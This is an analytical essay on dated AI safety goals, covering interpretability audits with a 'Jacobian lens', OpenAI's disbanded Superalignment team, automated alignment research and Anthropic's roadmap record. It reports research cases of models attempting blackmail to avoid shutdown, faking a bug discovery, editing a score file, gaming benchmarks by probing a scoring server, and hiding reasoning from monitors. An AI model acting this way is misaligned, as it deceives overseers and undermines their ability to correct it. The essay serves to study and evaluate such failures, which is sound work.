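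Researchers could also estimate the detection rate for real flaws with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team examines a model with interpretability tools and finds 20 problems, while another team tests its behaviour and finds 30. If 12 problems were found by both teams, the first team found 40% of the second team's problems. If its 20 problems are also 40% of all the problems in the model, the total is about 50. This total is too low if some problems are hard for both teams to find, and deliberate deception by a capable model might well be one of them.

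### Reading the words a model doesn't say

In July, Anthropic published what is probably the most impressive interpretability result of 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model is ready to output but may never output.

A language model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. A small change in h changes the model's state at the final layer, and therefore the words it is likely to produce immediately or later on. The researchers measured this effect across 1,000 prompts and averaged it:

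J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

This gives one matrix J for each layer. To read a state h, researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's output step to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens show which concepts the model could put into words at that point. Averaging over many prompts separates these concepts from ones that happen to affect the output in a single context.

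Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the flawed model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even in response to unrelated questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the flaw. The result is notable because one of the four teams in the original game never found the flaw. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew which two words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to pick them out of a list of mostly ordinary words.

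Another experiment shows why behavioural tests may not be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the scenario as a test. It didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then suppressed the internal representations of about 30 words and word fragments related to tests and fiction, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. The original runs, if independent, would have supported a claim that the true rate was below 2%.

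Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is cautious about that last step. In his review, collected in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he points out that the intervention may mainly have stopped the model from writing words like "test" in its reasoning, which would itself affect what it did next. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

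The lens also has a blind spot. When Anthropic's researchers prevented Claude from using these representations, it lost its more complex reasoning but still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, so a model can evidently do a lot without them. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad habit might become so well practised that it no longer shows up in the lens, and that a plan might depend on a concept with no one-word name. They consider the lens a useful addition to an audit but don't claim that monitoring it would be enough.

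### What it has added to audits of released models

Gurnee and colleagues returned to a puzzling episode from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that accompanied the model and reported its safety test results. An auditing program had given the model fabricated search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up interpretability progress. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the search results, so it had apparently taken the results for an attack meant to manipulate it. Nanda was very impressed, because he wouldn't have thought of that explanation on a first reading.

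The researchers also examined four episodes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score, and the lens showed "manipulation".

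These examples are fairly typical of what interpretability currently contributes. In each, auditors could already see something odd in the transcript, and the lens helped explain it. The explanation is valuable because an honest mistake and a deliberate deception need different fixes. But the 2027 goal is to detect problems, so explaining one that someone has already noticed doesn't count towards it.

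Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that investigators can then check by other means. His team reproduced several of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or his team made a mistake. He also reviewed Anthropic's attempt to give the lens to an automated auditor. The lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders in some settings but was much worse at recognising when models had cheated to get a higher score, which is one of the most common real problems. He doesn't expect the lens to flag everything important, and he expects many false positives. He says basically no existing interpretability technique is reliable enough to avoid these faults.

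### Nanda's case against relying on it

Nanda used to believe that only interpretability could lead to safeguards that people could really trust. The appealing argument for this view is that developers should look at an AI's thoughts, since a deceptive AI can say whatever they want to hear but faking its thoughts seems much harder.

He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Current tools miss some features and misdescribe others. Researchers can't easily measure their progress, because they have no independent record of what a network is doing. Signs of deception can be informative, but their absence proves little unless researchers know how much of the network they have missed. He doubts they could ever rule deception out. A sufficiently capable AI might also learn to organise its thoughts in a way the tools can't read.

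Nanda's conclusion is mainly about superintelligence, and he isn't very sure of it, since huge numbers of AI systems doing research might find something that people haven't. He recommends using interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. Even a mediocre tool is worth having if it fails in different cases from the others. For example, if a behavioural test misses 20% of flaws and an interpretability tool misses 50%, the two together miss only 10%, provided their failures are independent.

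Nanda's team has changed its work accordingly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team describes moving away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to work out a network's full internal mechanism. It now chooses a practical problem that it can measure on today's models and tries the simplest methods first. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet noticed that it was in a test, where a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

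Amodei's answer to this kind of pessimism, which he gave before the change at Google DeepMind, is that success isn't all or nothing. Every advance makes it easier to look inside models and improves the odds that powerful AI will go well. Nanda could agree with all of that. The Jacobian lens is a better argument for ambition. Gurnee and colleagues started from a broad scientific question, whether language models have anything like the shared mental workspace that some neuroscientists find in people, and ended up with a cheap tool that Nanda wants to try on Google's Gemini models. A team that worked only on immediate safety problems might not have asked that question. (Google DeepMind's approach does leave room for such work, as long as the researchers limit the time they spend exploring and then test the result on a practical task.)

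Researchers with ambitious goals for interpretability can also point out that the alternatives may get worse. Nanda himself doesn't expect monitoring of models' written reasoning to work forever, because more capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. That increases the need for interpretability without making it more likely to succeed.

### How close the 2027 goal is

If "by 2027" means by January 1, 2027, Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal on any reading that would interest a safety researcher. Even with ten guesses and its best tool, which wasn't an interpretability tool, the AuditBench auditor failed more than 40% of the time.

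On the easiest reading, "most problems" means most planted flaws of the kinds that researchers now use. A much better auditor with a full set of tools could plausibly find those by the end of 2027. AuditBench, from February 2026, predates the Jacobian lens, and its auditor was a small model even then. The best tool that doesn't use a model's internals already finds over 80% of the planted flaws that models learned from documents. But finding most planted flaws would be little evidence for interpretability unless a second group of auditors, with every other tool and no access to the model's internals, did noticeably worse.

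For a convincing test of the harder reading, outsiders would need to plant at least 29 different flaws in a current model, using various methods, and mix in a similar number of sound models. The auditors would have to say in advance what counted as an alarm. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about whether interpretability can find flaws that arise naturally, so Anthropic would also need a record of real problems that interpretability found before anyone noticed them in the model's behaviour. The published cases from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 don't amount to such a record. On present evidence, Amodei's forecast of 2030 to 2035 looks more realistic than his goal.

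## What became of OpenAI's goal to solve superintelligence alignment in four years?

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a goal of solving the whole technical problem of aligning superintelligence within four years, a broader goal than Amodei's for 2027, which covers one set of tools. It gave the goal to a new team, Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, and the team planned to have an automated alignment researcher do most of the work.

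In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Jan Leike on OpenAI’s massive push to make superintelligence safe*, Leike explained why the team would aim to align only the next generation of AI, the easier problem. If human researchers could align the current model's successor, an AI as capable as those researchers could align its own successor. People would have to do only the first step themselves, provided each step gave them enough confidence to trust the next model with the research.

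Many readers of the announcement thought OpenAI wanted to train a very good AI researcher. Leike said this was not the team's job, because such models were coming anyway. Its job was to make one trustworthy, and the plan for that had three parts:

- *Training.* People can't grade work they don't understand, so other AIs would help them. For example, one model might point out bugs in code that another had written. The team also wanted to learn how a model trained on tasks that people can grade would behave on tasks that they can't.
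- *Validation.* The team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Leike told Filan that it wouldn't train models on these tests, so the results would be independent evidence of whether a model was aligned or only pretending to be.
- *Stress tests.* The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught them.

Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If the AI's share takes no human time and people still have to do a fraction h of the work, they can get 1/h times as much done, which is 10 times as much if they do 10% and 1,000 times if they do 0.1%. So the last few tasks matter most. If the 10% left to people includes every judgement about which results to believe, research will go at most ten times faster, however quick the AI is.

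### Can a weak model teach a strong one?

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied how people could supervise an AI smarter than themselves. No such AI existed yet, so the researchers used a small, weak model in place of the people. They trained this small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, which included some mistakes. They also trained the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

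The large model might simply have copied its supervisor's mistakes. But it had probably learned most of what the task required already, in which case even poor labels could be enough to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues measured this with the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right and the large one gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after training on the flawed labels, it has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

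On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was only as capable as GPT-2. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies align their models. No method worked well in every setting, and Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept that nobody should deploy yet.

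They also gave two reasons why the real problem could be harder. A superhuman AI will probably know a lot about how people behave, so it may find human mistakes easy to imitate, whereas GPT-4 had no particular reason to learn how a small model goes wrong. And GPT-4 had read a lot of text by people who were good at these tasks, but nobody has written any superhuman text. Another difference is that GPT-4 had no motive to deceive its supervisor in these experiments.

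Still, this was a decent intermediate result. The researchers released their code, and others could repeat the experiment with any two models and compare scores. Theorists took it up within half a year, for example in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024).

A clear score also makes a problem easy to hand to AI agents, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project that did this. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days for $18,000. But according to *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, an online summary of the study, the gains didn't generalise, and the agents repeatedly gamed the scoring. One guessed the most common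 answers to maths problems, and another probed the scoring server for the correct labels.

### The end of the team

In November 2023, Sutskever voted as a member of OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team, ten months into the four-year project, and giving them other jobs.

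Half a dozen unnamed sources told Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never came close to receiving the promised 20% and that managers routinely rejected its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which supports the sources' general complaint but not their specific claim about the 20%.

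The promise was also hard to enforce. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the fourth. Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the promised amount would have become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more chips, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023.

The shortage weakens one of Leike's arguments for the plan. Critics had pointed out that an AI able to do alignment research could also make AI more powerful. Leike replied that if both kinds of research gained equally from automation, alignment would gain more in proportion, because far fewer people worked on it. But AI labour requires computing power, so alignment won't gain equally if it can't get chips.

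We can learn little from this history about how hard alignment is, because the team lost its leaders and ran short of chips and support within a year, long before anyone could tell whether its plan would work.

Other people have continued most parts of the 2023 plan. OpenAI as a whole now pursues the automated researcher. Its main method of validation is having monitors read the reasoning that models write before acting. Leike went to Anthropic, where researchers have run the auditing games described in the previous section, using deliberately flawed models much as planned in 2023. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who worked on the weak-to-strong experiments, is now there too. No one seems to have taken over the 2027 deadline, and OpenAI didn't mention it in its main statements on automated research in September 2026.

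### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has new dates instead. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had predicted the company would have an AI able to work at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and one capable of more advanced research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal, according to its own measurements. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

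By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders. But high-level planning still made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

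That last figure doesn't measure how much human time the agents saved, because even a single short correction counts as an intervention. But it also leaves out the tasks that failed, and half a day is much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. Either way, an AI that needs help this often is a long way from doing 99% of the work unaided.

A bigger difference between the new milestone and the old goal is that the milestone concerns an AI researcher's ability, whereas the Superalignment team took that ability for granted and treated trust as the problem to work on. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. That is true of its ability, but an intern that completes more tasks doesn't necessarily reach conclusions people can rely on.

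Pachocki (2026) seems to agree. His essay *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on the same day, argues that checking whether alignment methods work is now arguably more important than the methods themselves. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, and he doubts that people will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI's main check, reading models' written reasoning, is also becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, and supervision can teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at working without writing it down.

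Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he also says OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. These aims are in tension, though he may be sincere about both. The March 2028 target is part of the work on self-improving AI.

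### The same AI succeeds and fails

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how much research an AI can do alone. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, which did very well in one and badly in the other.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked Claude to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety training. For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour of computing time and saw the score before trying again. The score was a geometric mean across several benchmarks, so a method got zero if it left any one of them unimproved.

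The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they did better than no fix.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the humans. The comparison favored the AI, though, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best. Choosing the highest score from so many attempts also inflates the result,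 since some of that score is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining them.

One smaller experiment came close to Leike's original idea of using a model to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the score covered only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that score, so some of the gain may not carry over to anything else.

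In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to improve. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each, Claude had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and graphics processors. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

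They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Claude had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and its first ideas resembled the authors' own. But it dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In one project it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Its own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and Claude responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

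Two papers are a very small sample. An AI that succeeded at half of such projects would still fail at two random ones a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Newer models might do better. Even so, the contrast between the studies makes sense. An agent that gets a score every half hour can recover from poor judgement by trying something else, but Claude had no score to show that its research question deserved a better experiment. Chen and colleagues' agents can fix a fault once somebody has found it and built a good test for it, but alignment also requires people to find the faults nobody has a test for.

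### Would anyone notice if the research was wrong?

The most serious objection to the plan is that, even if AI judgement improves and agents start to produce papers that experts accept, people may be unable to tell good alignment research from work that is plausible but wrong. Filan put a version of this to Leike in 2023, suggesting that if people train one AI to criticise another's work, they may get criticism that only sounds right to them and then use it to approve work that has the same flaw.

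*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops the objection in detail. The objection applies even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Training rewards research that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that judges miss. AI mistakes may also look unlike human ones, and there will be far more papers to check. People might discover an error only after deploying a dangerous system.

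Combining good studies can also mislead. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly scheming. They run ten tests, each of which a harmless model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so a perfect record would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption that would let any scheming model pass. The same perfect record then leaves a probability of about 9%, and a thousand more tests built on that assumption would hardly lower it. AI researchers that are copies of one another may well share such assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no method of supervision that deals with the problem properly.

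Leike's main reply was that judging work is easier than producing it. People can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one, and employers can usually tell whether someone is doing a good job. He accepted that Filan's worry was valid and wanted to measure how large the effect was. For instance, researchers can plant a subtle flaw in some work and see whether people with an AI assistant find it. They can also train a copy of the assistant to tell flawed work from sound work. If the copy can spot 90% of the flaws but the assistant mentions only 60% when asked for criticism, the assistant is failing to report flaws it could detect.

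The rejected papers offer some support for Leike's view. The human reviewers were confident in their verdicts, and the AI reviewers had found many of the same weaknesses. But these were bad papers, and the human reviewers had spent months on the questions the papers covered. Nearly all the AI reviewers' verdicts on the drafts were negative, so nobody knows whether they would recognise a good paper. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that is good enough to convince people, and these cases don't test that.

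Chen and colleagues cite this objection as a reason to automate only the work that a benchmark can score. This is sensible, but agents can game a benchmark too. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and it may have missed other cases. People also still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure what matters. By the arithmetic of Leike's plan, that remaining human work limits how much automation can speed up the research.

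### What July 2027 can still bring

OpenAI is very unlikely to meet its original goal. It aimed to convince the machine learning and safety community that it had solved the problem, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now says that no laboratory has. OpenAI also expects its automated researcher in March 2028, eight months after the July 2027 deadline by which such a researcher was supposed to have solved it. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, AI could do a great deal of alignment research before that deadline. People would still need time to check the work, and Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring.

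The 2023 announcement also expressed a more modest hope that, if OpenAI couldn't become very confident in its solutions, its findings would at least help people plan. By July 2027, people could have a fair amount of evidence to help them do that. Companies may by then be routinely using agents to fix measurable faults before they release a model. Kirgis and colleagues also plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers, which should show whether AI judgement is improving.

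The most useful result by that date would be a direct test of the objection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This doesn't require a superintelligence, or even an automated researcher. If the second team kept missing serious errors, companies would have a strong reason not to hand the research over to AI in 2028.

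## Can a laboratory's dated safety goals be checked?

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team one very large goal and four years to meet it, so nobody could say after the first year whether the work was on schedule. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, from February 2026, contains much smaller goals, most due within a year. By December 2026 the company's archive held seven concluded goals, so people can see how well a laboratory keeps to such goals and how much of the result outsiders can check.

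Anthropic's dated safety goals cover security (stopping anyone from stealing or tampering with the models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use), alignment and policy. Anthropic picks each goal and its date, and for some it states how confident it is of succeeding. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to report whether it meets its goals. The company must also discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

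Anthropic grades its own results. Roughly once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that review doesn't cover substantive outcomes. The reviewer could so confirm that Anthropic had published a grade for each goal without checking whether the grades were right.

### The promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy relied mainly on conditions instead of dates. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached that level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. If Anthropic misses a roadmap goal, it has to say so but can keep building models.

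In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote to the old promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, so the change worried them less than it worried others.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the new version. The ability levels meant to trigger stricter safeguards had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But even a large laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and a company that stopped alone could lose its lead to less careful competitors.

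Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it at length. He argues, among other things, that the old rule made honest risk assessment harder, because the company had a strong motive to find that a model wasn't dangerous if declaring it dangerous meant a ruinous pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could automate most AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Zvi thinks a third situation is the most likely, in which a close competitor has worse safety measures. The policy contains no promise to delay in that case, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

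### The record so far

The last column shows when Anthropic reported each outcome, which can be later than when it finished the work.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome, according to Anthropic | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three experimental security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Completed, with two projects | April 2 |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | April 1, 2026 | High | Completed on March 29 | April 2 |
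| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | July 1, 2026 | None given | Completed | July 8 |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs | May 15, 2026, later moved to September 30 | None given | "Broadly achieved" in substance | October 19 |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None given | Broadly achieved in full | October 19 |
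| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour fit its constitution | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired | October 19 |
| Find ways round the safety filters at least as well as all outside bounty hunters together | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Completed on October 6 | October 19 |

This record looks good, but some entries are hard to interpret. Anthropic recorded the policy proposals as complete a week after they were due, and the entry doesn't show whether the proposals were late or only the update was.

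On May 5, ten days before the list was due, Anthropic postponed its goal for a secure research environment by four and a half months. It wanted to put the same people and money into general security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It had also become sceptical that isolated computer networks were feasible in the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had gone beyond the original list by building working prototypes, but it had put other work ahead of the physical security meant to go with them.

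Anthropic's rule is that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't carry it out. Changing priorities may well have been the right decision, but an outsider can't tell whether a company has changed its priorities or fallen behind.

The archive marks every goal as completed or retired, and none as missed. The stated confidence is also too vague to score, since "moderate" might mean 55% or 80%. If Anthropic gave probabilities, and met about seven in ten of the goals it had rated 70% likely, people would have a reason to trust its estimates for the goals that matter most.

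Five goals were still open after the October update. Two are policy proposals due in December and January. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble, and a system that investigates cyberattacks on its own. The last goal, a broad improvement in security, is due on July 1, 2027.

### Beating the bounty hunters

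Anthropic uses filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them, known as jailbreaks. Its goal was to develop an in-house method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all these outsiders combined. Anthropic had a technical approach in mind but warned that this was a research problem and progress might be hard to predict.

The laboratory reported success almost three months early. The new automated system attempted eight questions from bounties that had run between April 20 and September 11, 2026, each against three generations of the filters. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

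Luck is a poor explanation for this. Even if the three generations of filters are so similar that there were only eight independent comparisons, a system with an even chance in each would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight.

The scoring leaves more room for doubt. The goal was to match the hunters' *collective* abilities, but the published figures compare the system with the best single submission. If the hunters found ten different weaknesses for one question and the system found one that was worse than any of them, the system would win, even though the hunters had given Anthropic ten times as many weaknesses to fix. Anthropic says it also judged the system's findings to be more substantial in aggregate, which was the test it had set, but its October update gives no figures for that judgement. The goal also covered chemical weapons, but the published comparison used only the filters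 for biological ones.

An outsider with access could have graded this goal because it specified an opponent, a shared set of questions and a clear standard for winning. Anthropic can't safely publish working jailbreaks for weapons questions, but it could give both sets of findings to an independent expert who doesn't know which came from the machine. Until someone does that, or Anthropic publishes the fuller account it has promised, the result is a plausible but unconfirmed claim by the company that set the test.

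Even a confirmed success would mainly show that Anthropic can find weaknesses faster. It would still have to fix them.

### A goal that ended without a grade

Claude's constitution describes the kind of entity Anthropic wants Claude to be and the principles Claude should follow. The goal was to check more systematically that Anthropic's training and Claude's behaviour fit that description. This goal had several parts, and the October update treated them differently.

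Anthropic said it had kept the public version of its constitution current. It had originally promised to update that version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying, inside or outside the company, a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the 90 days can now start later. Outsiders can tell when the public document was updated, but not which version Anthropic used in training.

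Anthropic was moderately confident that it could systematically review a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training. It did so, and the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. Anthropic therefore stopped doing the review routinely, and a recent repeat also flagged nothing.

That might mean the data was fine, or that the review was bad at finding problems. Anthropic could tell which by planting violations in the sample and counting how many the review caught, as researchers do in auditing games. Its update doesn't mention such a test.

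Anthropic also had only moderate confidence in its goal for using interpretability, partly because the techniques might take longer than the time available before a release. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included evidence from it. Anyone can check the second claim by reading the cards. But the goal was for interpretability to reveal something that tests of behaviour alone would not, and Anthropic didn't say in its update whether interpretability had done so.

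Anthropic planned to test its case for Claude's alignment thoroughly, probably by checking whether its methods could detect deliberately misaligned models. It had high confidence in the parts of the assessment that didn't need interpretability, though it acknowledged that its earlier exercises weren't extensive enough to count as thorough. In October it said it had done these tests and published the findings, but less extensively than it had intended. This was the clearest shortfall, and it came in an area where Anthropic had been more confident.

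Anthropic also said in the update that alignment with the constitution was now a core measure in its automated assessments, reported for every model assessed. It then retired the goal while it considers which goals are most useful for alignment. It will publish more about its thinking later and plans at least to keep following the 90-day rule.

An impartial outsider would probably have graded this goal as partly met. "Thoroughly" can be read loosely or strictly, much like "reliably" in Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability, and nobody had set a number of tests in advance. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the shortfall, but it did so on October 19, 18 days after the target date. The roadmap now has no dated alignment goal, although alignment is one of its four areas.

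### Who should do the grading?

Williams and Freund say that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" under this arrangement. They would have liked Anthropic to promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the roadmap goals, which would be easy to check. They still ended up more positive than they began, because they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep, and because specific goals make it easier to judge Anthropic's progress.

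Zvi is much more critical. The new policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but he objects that Anthropic decides what counts as one. He also thinks the planned measures do little about the central danger of automated AI research, which is that AI might quickly become far more capable than the people supervising it. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep its old promises, but that people had relied on them when making important decisions, and that breaking them made future cooperation harder.

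Karnofsky responds to the charge that nothing happens after a missed goal by arguing that public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are still strong incentives. Staff might also work harder towards a goal they can reach than towards one that seems hopeless. He has a point, since Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better filters, and the bounty-hunter goal suggests that a date can have the same effect. But embarrassment depends on somebody noticing the missed goal, which is harder when the company writes the only account of what happened.

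Anthropic says it can't yet rely on outside reviewers because few organisations are set up to do the work. It requires outside review only when a Risk Report both covers a model that could automate most AI research and omits important information from its public version. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method of one Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low, so outsiders can evidently do some useful grading already.

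Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". One supporting argument, based on experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". A reader can question each claim separately, which is harder to do with a single word such as "completed".

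### Dates and conditions

A goal dated January 1, 2027 falls due that day regardless of how Anthropic judges its models, so nobody can dispute whether it is due. But AI may advance faster than the schedule allows for. Anthropic's broad security improvements aren't due until July 2027. If automated research arrives early that year, which the company considers plausible, the company could reach its most dangerous threshold with months of security work left, and its roadmap wouldn't require it to wait.

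A safety requirement tied to a model's capabilities doesn't depend on a forecast of AI progress, as a dated goal does. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets requirements of this kind. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. If AI progress speeds up, the requirements apply earlier without anyone having to change a date.

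But somebody has to decide when the condition is met, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard that can be. Under the current version, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks set to increase further. If progress normally increases effective computing power ninefold each year, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold increase.

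In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. It admitted that the threshold was difficult to define. METR's later estimate of progress at Anthropic is close to the doubling in the rule, but its range is too wide to show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

When a commitment depends on a condition, the dispute therefore shifts from whether the laboratory finished the work to whether the condition has been met. A company that would then have to stop has an obvious interest in saying it has not.

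### When a test stops a release

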